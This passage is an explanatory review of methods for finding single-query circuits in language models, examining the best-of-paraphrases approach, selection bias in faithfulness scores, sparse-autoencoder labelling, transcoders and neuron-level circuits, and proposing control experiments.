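| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | nine rewordings of the question by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model |
| MMLU, nine subjects | 1,595 | nine rewordings of the question by GPT-4o |

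Only the exam questions have paraphrases in the ordinary sense, with the answer options left unchanged. An IOI "paraphrase" has different names and usually a different right answer. If the names also come in the other order, GPT-2 Small may handle it differently, as Franco and colleagues found. Arithmetic paraphrases reorder the numbers. Two numbers have only one other order, so BoN can choose between two circuits. Five numbers have up to 119 other orders, and BoN uses at most nine of them.

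BoN scores the edges only once per query, but it has to test all the candidates again for each new circuit size. Two variants save computation by building circuits of intermediate sizes without running the model. Interpolated BoN (iBoN) starts with the largest BoN winner below the desired size and adds the highest-scoring new edges from the next larger winner. For a circuit of 3,500 edges, it takes the whole 2,000-edge winner and adds 1,500 edges from the 5,000-edge one. The two winners may come from different paraphrases, so the result can mix two rankings.

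The other variant, BoN with a constraint-adaptive score matrix (BoN-CSM), merges all the winners into one ranking. It assigns each edge a tier based on the smallest winner that contains it, then sorts the edges by tier and by score within each tier. A circuit of a given size consists of the top edges in this ranking, so larger circuits always contain the smaller ones. One drawback is that an edge from the smallest winner stays in the top tier even if every larger winner leaves it out.

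### Forty times fewer edges

On MMLU questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, BoN circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model) have an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits built from the query alone need about 200,000 edges (51.7%) to reach that level. Circuits from iBoN and BoN-CSM are less faithful than BoN's but clearly more faithful than those from the query alone. BoN also does best on IOI, arithmetic and ARC Challenge.

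Wu and Barez repeated some of the tests on bigger models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BoN circuits with 5,000 edges (0.3% of the model) have an average NDF of 0.4, a level that single-query circuits don't reach even with 300,000 edges.

On the astronomy questions, BoN takes an average of 25 seconds per query with one paraphrase, 66 seconds with four and 132 seconds with nine. Making the EAP-IG calculation more precise instead, by using 500 integration steps, takes 120 seconds and doesn't improve the circuits.

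Adding paraphrases can never lower the score, because BoN keeps the best circuit, but the gains get smaller. Wu and Barez suggest that later paraphrases mostly repeat information from earlier ones. But the gains would also shrink if the candidates were independent. If each had a 10% chance of being faithful, the chance of finding at least one faithful circuit would be 41% with five candidates, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty.

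An average NDF of 0.6 could describe very different sets of circuits. Every circuit might miss the model's L by 40% of the gap between the two queries, or 60% of the circuits might match perfectly while the rest score 0. Some circuits may also overshoot the model's L. Describing the result as recovering 60% of the model's performance is therefore slightly misleading.

### What the failure of averaging says about noise

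Averaging should help if the errors in the scores are independent across prompts. It may have failed because the same errors recur in every paraphrase, or because real differences between the paraphrases cancel out the benefit.

It is also possible that more accurate scores would help little, because scores for separate edges don't determine whether a set of edges works. The averaged ranking would then be no more likely than any other ranking to give a faithful circuit, and BoN would beat it by trying ten.

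Another experiment by Wu and Barez supports this last explanation. They added random noise to the query's own edge scores nine times, built a circuit from each version, and kept the best circuit among these nine and the original. On the astronomy questions, this could find small, faithful circuits. Adding noise helped because the search can discard the circuits that the noise made worse. It should not have helped if noise in the scores were the whole problem.

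The comparison between averaging and BoN was also uneven, since averaging produced one circuit and BoN chose from ten. A fairer test would be to make ten averages, each leaving out a different one of the ten prompts, and keep the best circuit. If that matched BoN, BoN's advantage would come from having ten attempts.

### From a small circuit to a sparse computation

Wu and Barez conclude that the model answers even complex questions through compact circuits, and that single-query EAP-IG gives a false impression of a much denser mechanism. This conclusion requires four claims:

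1. A circuit with 5,000 edges gives nearly the same L as the model when all other edges carry corrupted values.
2. The match isn't a coincidence, so the circuit responds to the question much as the model does.
3. The intact model produces its answer through these same edges.
4. No large set of other edges also contributes to the answer.

If all four hold, the part of the model that distinguishes the query from its corrupted version is small. The BoN results directly measure only whether the circuit's L matches the model's, and an average NDF of 0.6 means the match is partial.

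The existence of a small matching circuit would by itself reveal little about the mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves, under simplifying assumptions, that many circuits with little overlap can produce almost the same output. If each edge adds a certain amount to the output, different sets of edges must have nearly equal totals because there are so many possible sets. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the number of possible 5,000-edge circuits has more than 11,000 digits, so some would almost certainly match L by accident. Surprisingly, BoN often finds a good match among only ten circuits.

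### How much selection alone could achieve

BoN picks the candidate circuit with the best NDF on the query and then reports that same NDF, which overstates how faithful the candidates are as a group.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose L is 3 for the full model and 0 on the corrupted query, and each candidate's L is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 9, regardless of how the model works. Let $d$ be the candidate's distance from the model's L, divided by 3. Then $d$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, NDF is $1 - \min(d, 1)$, and a single candidate has an average NDF of 0.25. For ten independent candidates, the expected value of the smallest $d$ is

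$$\frac{2}{10 + 1} \approx 0.18$$

so the best candidate has an average NDF of about 0.82.

Real candidates aren't independent because they share many edges, so selection should have a smaller effect on them than in this example. But the scatter in the example corresponds to NFS values between −1 and 3, which is realistic for exam questions. Two of the 5,000-edge circuits for the marketing questions had NFS values of 2.15 and −1.57. On the astronomy questions, going from a single circuit to BoN raises the average NDF from about 0.2 to about 0.6 at this size, which is a smaller gain than selection alone produces in the example. Luck could therefore explain the whole improvement in principle, though this doesn't show that it does.

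Faithfulness can also jump as a circuit grows, as it did for sample 78. Because BoN chooses a new winner at every size, it might be picking out isolated good scores. The iBoN results are some evidence against this. iBoN doesn't select its 3,500-edge circuits by their own scores, yet they still beat single-query circuits on average, so the winners' good scores generally persist when other edges are added. But the first 2,000 edges still come from a circuit chosen for its score on the same query, so the effect of a lucky match could partly remain.

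### Random circuits, added noise and edge swaps

Wu and Barez compared paraphrases with three other ways to produce ten candidates. In each case, they kept the circuit with the highest NDF. On the astronomy questions, the results were:

| Source of the candidates | Result |
|---|---|
| Query and nine paraphrases | NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 edges |
| Randomly chosen edges | NDF stays near 0.2 up to 50,000 edges |
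| Query's scores with added noise | some small, faithful circuits, but worse than paraphrases |
| Query's circuit with 10% or 30% of its edges replaced at random | some small, faithful circuits, but worse than paraphrases |

The random circuits rule out the simplest form of the objection, that any ten small circuits would include a good one. But a lucky match is likely only if L varies across the candidates. Small random circuits probably all leave L near its corrupted value, so choosing the best of them makes little difference, whereas L varies much more across EAP-IG circuits.

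The results for larger random circuits add to this concern. Between 50,000 and about 200,000 edges, the best of ten random circuits beats the single-query EAP-IG circuit. Wu and Barez suggest that larger random circuits are more likely to include all the critical edges. They are, but if an answer required just ten particular edges, a random circuit of 100,000 edges would include all ten only about once in 750,000 attempts. More likely, many edges can replace one another, or the larger circuits move L enough for one in ten to match by luck.

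Added noise and edge swaps are better controls because they keep much of EAP-IG's original ranking. Paraphrases beat both, which suggests they provide more than random variation. However, the result may depend on how much the candidates differ. Too little noise changes only the edges near the cut-off and gives ten nearly identical circuits, while too much makes the circuits almost random. Wu and Barez tried two levels of noise and two levels of swapping. The comparison would be more convincing if they adjusted the noise until the candidates overlapped as much as the paraphrase circuits do.

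Another useful control would be to take the candidate circuits from nine unrelated astronomy questions. These circuits should change L about as much as the paraphrase circuits do, but contain no information about this question. If the best of them scored just as well, the paraphrases would be adding little beyond variety. The IOI experiment is already close to this control, since its "paraphrases" are other queries in the dataset.

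### Edges that recur

Wu and Barez also looked for a common mechanism behind the different candidates. For one randomly chosen IOI query, they compared seven circuits of 500 edges in GPT-2 Small. One came from the query, five from its paraphrases, and one was a capability circuit based on 1,000 queries. All seven shared 66 edges, and circuits for other randomly chosen queries also had many edges in common. The average Jaccard index across the IOI dataset was about 0.3, so two circuits of 500 edges with that index share about 230.

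This is far more than chance would produce. Two random 500-edge circuits would share

$$\frac{500^2}{32{,}491} \approx 7.7$$

edges on average, for a Jaccard index of 0.008. The expected number of edges common to seven random circuits is

$$32{,}491 \times \left(\frac{500}{32{,}491}\right)^7 \approx 7 \times 10^{-9}$$

Having 66 edges in all seven circuits is high even given this much pairwise overlap. If each edge in one circuit had an independent 46% chance of appearing in each of the other six, only about five edges would appear in all seven. Some edges must therefore recur much more often than others.

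But beating random circuits is easy if EAP-IG gives certain edges high scores on almost any prompt. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares EAP-IG circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The median Jaccard index between two tasks is 0.11. For IOI and two tasks about the colours and locations of objects, the average is 0.27, almost as high as for paraphrases of one IOI query. (The comparison is rough, because those circuits come from larger models and from scores averaged over 500 examples.)

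In the same study, nearly all the edges common to every task connect one MLP block to another, and they are spread through the whole depth of the model. Removing this "MLP backbone" shrinks the circuits by at least half but lowers the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the backbone doesn't account for all the overlap between tasks.

The scoring method can also make circuits look alike. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG circuits of whole components for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. When they used EAP-IG and RelP on the same task, the index was only 0.23. Since Wu and Barez found all seven circuits with EAP-IG, the method could account for some of the shared edges. One could check this by scoring a year-completion prompt and counting how many of the 66 edges are among its top 500.

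All seven circuits contain the same 66 edges, so any difference in faithfulness must come from the other 434 edges in each circuit. The 23 edges that appear in every circuit except the one from the original query are more informative. EAP-IG may have underestimated their effects on that query, or the model may rely on them less there. Activation patching could distinguish these explanations by measuring the 23 effects exactly, which would take about half a second at the speed ACDC reached in GPT-2 Large.

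Researchers could also test the recurring edges as a circuit, although requiring an edge to appear in every candidate may be too strict. In the largest model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges found under all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found under three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap. The equivalent for a query circuit would be to keep edges that appear in at least half of the ten candidates. Researchers would not be choosing this circuit by its score on the query, so its NDF would be free of selection bias. But voting on edges is similar to averaging their scores, so it may fail in the same way.

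### Several circuits can pass the same test

Even when a circuit matches the model and the match isn't luck, the model may use different edges or many more. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by training an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could run every possible circuit with everything else removed. Eighty-five circuits had perfect accuracy, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

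Preferring sparser circuits did not single out one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network learned several logic functions at once, at least up to four. Language models are much larger but also learn many more tasks, so we can't tell from these toy networks how many circuits to expect in a language model.

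The XOR circuits had to give the right output on every kind of input, whereas a query circuit has to match the model on only one input. But NDF requires a circuit to match the strength of the model's preference as well as its answer.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* found multiple circuits for IOI in GPT-2 Small by penalising each new search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both scored the right name higher than the other name on every prompt but shared only 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected by chance. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged about 930 edges and had only 11 in common. These circuits were run with all other edges set to zero, and their accuracy was measured only by which name scored higher.

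The complements of BoN circuits score low, but that doesn't rule out alternatives like these. The complement of the 1,158-edge circuit contains 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges, yet it gets only 46% of prompts right. Losing the 96 shared edges, or running alongside thousands of other edges, is enough to stop the 1,289-edge circuit from working.

A stricter matching target seems to reduce the variety among circuits. When the researchers used Edge Pruning on IOI, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 with a loss that rewarded only the right answer, and 0.34 with a loss that required a match with the model's whole output distribution. BoN might therefore find more consistent circuits if it chose winners by KL divergence instead of NDF.

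The same paper describes a circuit with just three edges that gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value channel of head L10H7, and from that head to the logits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this same head lowers L in the intact model.

A likely explanation is that L10H7 lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it should attend about equally to every position. In the Amy prompt, it would lower the logit for "Laura" twice and the logit for "Amy" once, leaving "Amy" ahead. The circuit would then get the right answer through a head that normally lowers that answer's logit. BoN circuits, which run with corrupted values instead of zeros, may be less prone to this, but a high NDF doesn't rule it out.

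One could check whether the BoN candidates include more than one faithful circuit by counting those that reach an NDF of 0.8 and measuring how much they overlap. If two of them shared few edges, reporting only the highest-scoring circuit would understate how much of the model can produce the answer.

### A test on inputs the search has not used

The best way to test for lucky selection is to measure the chosen circuit on inputs that weren't used to choose it. After BoN has picked a circuit, GPT-4o could write several new rewordings of the question. Researchers would then run all ten candidates on each rewording and compare the chosen circuit with the average of the other nine. That average is a useful baseline because a rewording that changes the model's mechanism would probably lower the other circuits' scores too. In the earlier example with scattered L values, a circuit chosen by luck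 would fall from an NDF of 0.82 to about 0.25. A circuit that had captured how the model uses the question should keep most of its lead over the others.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a similar test of capability circuits, which were found with one sample of prompts and tested on another. Accuracy on the new sample averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its level on the original sample's test prompts, depending on the model. The circuits worked on new prompts even though their edges varied between searches. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three repeated searches.

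If a BoN winner kept its lead on new paraphrases, it probably didn't win by luck. If it lost its lead, the result would be harder to interpret, because the circuit might be correct for the original wording only.

Changing only the corrupted query would avoid this problem, because the model would still process the original query in the same way. For exam questions, a different empty instruction, such as "Choose one of the following options", would remove the same information but put different values on the edges outside the circuit. A circuit that carries the question's content to the answer should match the model under either instruction, but one that matched only because of a lucky mixture of values probably would not. For each question, this test would need one run to store the new corrupted values and one run for each of the ten candidates, but no new edge scores.

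## What a query circuit explains about an answer

A query circuit that passes every test may still not tell a user why the model gave its answer. Wu and Barez illustrate their task with an exam question about a 35-year-old man with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and leg pain that gets worse when he puts weight on his legs. The model gives a probability of 0.81 to option A, avascular necrosis of the femoral head (the death of bone tissue in the hip), and the circuit in the illustration gives it 0.56.

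A query circuit could support three increasingly strong claims. The first is that its edges reproduce the model's answer, which NDF measures. The second is that the same edges carry the decisive information when the whole model is running. The third, which a clinician would want, is that the circuit provides a human-readable reason for the answer. A good reason for option A would be that doctors often treat sarcoidosis with steroids, which can damage the blood supply to the hip, while a bad one would be that words like "legs" often occur near words like "femoral".

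A clinician couldn't tell from the edges alone which reason applies. In both cases, information passes from the question to option A through attention heads and MLP blocks, and the circuit is a list of entries such as "layer 5, head 12 to layer 9, MLP". To get a reason from the list, someone has to find out what the edges carry. The list still helps a researcher by narrowing down where to look and intervene. Together with necessity tests and tests on new inputs, it can also support the claim about the intact model.

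### Labelling nodes with sparse autoencoders

Each node in GPT-2 Small outputs 768 numbers per token, and a single number rarely stands for a recognisable concept. A common explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo this spreading. It turns a vector $x$ from the model into a much longer vector $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

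$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the output. Researchers describe a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or have a language model do so.

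Researchers can also remove a feature to see what it does. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$, removing it changes $x$ to $x - f_i d_i$ and leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error.

Wu and Barez find the circuit first and use SAEs only to label its nodes, so a poor SAE can produce wrong labels but can't change the circuit's edges or its NDF.

### Removing gender features from GPT-2 Small

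They tested this combination on a dataset of 986 prompts that reveal gender stereotypes, such as "The doctor said that". On 50 of them, GPT-2 Small gave the stereotypical gender a probability more than 0.5 higher than the other gender. For each of these 50 prompts, they wrote nine paraphrases and built ten circuits. They kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8.

They then removed the gender-related SAE features found in each prompt's best circuit and measured how far the bias fell, and did the same for its worst circuit:

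| Measure of bias | Average cut, best circuits | Average cut, worst circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in logits | 0.810 | 0.234 |
| Difference in probability | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| Difference in logits, per feature removed | 0.073 | 0.014 |

The differences between best and worst are highly significant (p < 0.0001), but the effect on the model is small. Removing the features left 88% of the original probability bias of 0.542. The cut in logits looks larger because logits are on a logarithmic scale. Across all 50 prompts, the average logit bias was about 3.3, which makes the favoured pronoun about 27 times as probable as the other. A cut of 0.81 would reduce that to about 12 times.

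The experiment is some evidence that the circuits with high NDF didn't match the model by luck. Wu and Barez chose the circuits by how well they matched L, and the cut in bias is a separate measure. If the matches were accidental, we would have little reason to expect the features in the best circuits to matter more. The number of features removed doesn't seem to explain the difference. Dividing the total cuts by the cuts per feature suggests about 11 features for the best circuits and 17 for the worst, though a ratio of averages gives only a rough estimate.

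The result covers only 32 prompts, 3% of the dataset, chosen because the model was strongly biased on them and a faithful circuit existed. Comparing the best of ten circuits with the worst also exaggerates the benefit of a high NDF, since the worst may be missing the main route to the answer. A more useful comparison would be to remove the same number of gender features from nodes outside the circuit, or to remove gender features throughout the model. If either worked as well, the effect would be mostly due to the SAEs rather than the circuit.

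A further test used all 50 prompts, with one circuit built from each prompt alone. The logit bias fell by an average of 0.912 with the 27 circuits that had an NDF above 0.8, and by 0.320 with the other 23. The high-NDF group also started with a larger average bias (3.435 against 3.090, p = 0.01), but that difference is too small to explain the result by itself, because the bias fell by 27% in the high-NDF group and 10% in the other. Measured in probability, the two groups started with almost the same bias, which fell by 0.066 in the high-NDF group and 0.038 in the other.

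But Wu and Barez also observe that faithful circuits are easier to find when the model is more confident. Some prompts may have a clearer mechanism, which would make the circuit more faithful and the gender features easier to find. Comparing the best and worst circuits for the same prompt avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence.

### The circuit for "The doctor said that"

Wu and Barez examined one of these circuits by hand. The corrupted query is "The woman said that", and L is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she". They used the first prompt in the dataset with an L above 1 and a 100-edge circuit with an NDF above 0.9, rather than picking one for its readable labels. They ran the circuit, passed each node's output through an SAE, and listed the five most active features at each of the six tokens, or up to 30 features per node.

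Early nodes, such as the MLP block in layer 3, mostly have features for doctors and medicine. Features for men become more prominent in the middle layers. The attention block in layer 4 has features for doctors, men and women, and has edges to many later nodes. Every node with features for women also has features for men, but the MLP blocks in layers 5 and 11 have features for men and none for women.

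This is roughly what we would expect if the model associates doctors with men, but the explanation is incomplete. The MLP block in layer 9 has features for women, although neither of the two nodes that feed into it in the circuit does. Wu and Barez give this as an example of how circuits may omit computations and SAE features may be unreliable.

A simpler explanation is that features for women could come from the corrupted query, "The woman said that". While the circuit runs, every edge outside it carries a value from that query, including all the other edges into the MLP block in layer 9. A feature for women that appears in the attention heads of the first layer could have the same source. Researchers could check by labelling the same nodes during an ordinary run on the doctor sentence. Any feature that disappeared would belong to the disrupted run and shouldn't be used to explain the model's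 answer.

The labels are also less precise than the circuit. No public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small covers individual attention heads, so a label for an attention block may describe a head that isn't in the circuit.

Plausible labels are weak evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs, and even causal analyses, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Removing features and measuring the effect, as in the bias experiment, is therefore more convincing than reading the labels.

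### Circuits built from trained features

Other methods start with units that are meant to be readable:

| Method | Unit | What needs training | Where unfaithfulness can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query circuit with SAE labels | Edge between heads and MLP blocks | SAEs, for the labels only | Lucky matches, alternative circuits, wrong labels |
| Sparse feature circuit | SAE feature | An SAE for each location studied | Whatever the SAEs fail to rebuild |
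| Circuit tracing | Transcoder feature | A transcoder that imitates all the MLP blocks | A transcoder that works differently from the model |
| Neuron-level circuit | MLP neuron | Nothing for the circuit, though some labelling tools need training | Approximate scores, wrong descriptions |

In a sparse feature circuit, a method that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, the nodes are SAE features inside the original model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, because SAEs are imperfect, the standard evaluation treats the difference between the activation $x$ and the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ as one more node, which joins the circuit if its score is high enough. This keeps the part the SAE missed from being left out unnoticed, but nobody can read what that part contains.

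SAE features are also awkward for tracing a computation through an MLP block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that each feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They therefore proposed transcoders, which approximate an MLP block's computation using a wider layer in which few units are active at once.

Circuit tracing uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model has 10 million features. They tested it on prompts that the model had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When the transcoder replaced the model's MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of these prompts.

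To explain one prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the model's exactly, but the method guarantees this on every prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is correct. They test the mechanism by changing features and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts, and report that the results are "generally qualitatively consistent", with some deviations.

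One of their graphs explains how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Separate paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method can't explain. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later extended the graphs to include attention patterns.

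A more serious problem is that the transcoder can learn shortcuts. Its training penalises each active feature according to

$$\tanh\big(c \cdot \|W_{\text{dec}}\| \cdot a\big)$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ contains everything the feature writes to all layers, joined into one long vector. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 writes a vector of length 1 to one layer. If it also writes such a vector to a later layer, the length of $W_{\text{dec}}$ rises from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. Using a separate feature for the later layer would double the penalty. The shortcut is therefore cheaper, and when $c$ is large it is almost free, because tanh levels off.

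Suppose a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first working out "Texas" and then "Austin". The transcoder could learn early features that write both "Texas" and "Austin" directly, and the graph would then lack the step from "Texas" to "Austin". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of error in a small network whose true algorithm was known. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but in some cases cross-layer and single-layer transcoders suggest sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

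### Circuits built from neurons

Recent work on neurons suggests that readable units don't have to be trained. Each MLP neuron has a single activation that scales a fixed vector, and the block adds the result to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the numbers in the block's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations instead made circuits for subject-verb agreement about 100 times smaller. When they ranked neurons by RelP score, the top 200 or so gave nearly perfect faithfulness on held-out sentences, comparable to SAE features.

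Those are capability circuits, but Arora and colleagues also traced single prompts in the model's chat version. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high scores, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

Changing the activations in any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

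This is good evidence that the model works out the state as a step towards naming the capital, which an edge list for the same question couldn't show. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because they were easy to interpret, and the other 234 may have less clear roles. They also chose how strongly to change each group, up to four times the original activation in either direction. And because RelP holds attention patterns fixed, the neuron circuit has the same limitation as the "DAG" graph.

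Researchers still debate whether neurons are readable enough in general. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, but these mostly represent related concepts.

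One example shows how a description can go wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron in layer 28 adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's automated description covers only what makes it fire and doesn't mention John.

The number of neurons may be a bigger obstacle than working out what each one means. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000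 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A circuit for one answer can be much smaller because it only has to account for one contrast, but these figures suggest that results from an 8-billion-parameter model may not carry over to much larger ones.

### Whether to stay inside the original model

Wu and Barez argue for finding circuits inside the original model because replacement models are expensive to train and often reconstruct the original's activations poorly. A query circuit can be found in any model whose weights are available, and its faithfulness score measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behavior. In circuit tracing, the replacement model's output matches the original's whether or not its mechanism does. Wu and Barez still consider the two approaches complementary, because the transcoder features used in circuit tracing are more detailed.

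Every edge in a query circuit exists in the original model. This is a clear advantage for showing which connections matter, but a much weaker one for explaining why the model gave its answer. A faithful circuit needn't be the one that the intact model relies on, and when SAEs supply the labels, their errors affect the explanation, though not the circuit.

The argument for moving away from the original model is that its large components are hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues note that a single attention head or MLP block does many unrelated jobs, so knowing that a block matters reveals little about what it did for this answer. Even an edge between two heads can carry different signals on different prompts, as ACC++ showed for name order. A trained feature with an accurate label is more informative, provided the model really computes with it.

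Neurons weaken this argument because they are both small and already part of the model. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that a network's own mechanisms are readable enough to study directly. That is a working hypothesis, but it seems sensible to try neurons before training a replacement. One could split each MLP block in a query circuit into its highest-scoring neurons and measure NDF again. Arora and colleagues restricted their search to 1,000 neurons, which limited the number of possible edges to about 500,000. Their circuits still needed about 100,000 of those edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, so smaller units don't necessarily give a shorter explanation.

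### Long answers and long lists

Query circuits explain one token. That works for an exam question, where the answer is a letter, but most uses of a language model involve longer answers, and each new token requires another pass through the model. Wu and Barez say that tracing effects across edges and passes is too complex for existing methods. One could give the model a complete answer $y$ and score it as a whole:

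$$\log P(y \mid q) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. But earlier words in an answer help predict later ones. After "avascular", the word "necrosis" is likely whatever the patient's symptoms are, so much of the circuit would explain how the model completes a medical term.

A related problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning before choosing a letter. The circuit for the final "A" might mostly copy a conclusion from earlier text, and the edges that led to that conclusion would have acted many tokens before. This also matters for safety investigations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team now focuses on such questions rather than on decomposing models completely. A query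 circuit could explain one token in such an episode, but someone would first have to identify the token at which the model made its decision.

Even for one token, the labels become unmanageable as the circuit grows. A 5,000-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct can involve up to 528 heads and MLP blocks. Listing five features for each of these at every token of a 100-token question would give up to 264,000 entries, many of them repeated. Wu and Barez read the labels for their 100-edge circuit by hand and concede that circuits with hundreds or thousands of edges are hard for people to inspect. Circuit tracing has the same difficulty. Its pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

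Software can group and describe the units, and Arora and colleagues have since built a system that does this for neuron circuits. The descriptions then need testing. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model only a neuron's description and asked it to predict the neuron's activations. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, at least where the neuron was strongly active.

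Researchers could test a proposed reason for a whole answer in a similar way, by using it to predict how the model will respond to a changed question. If the model chose avascular necrosis because of steroids, adding that the man has never taken them should make option A less likely. If it only connected "legs" with "femoral", that addition should make little difference, and moving the pain to another part of the body should matter more.
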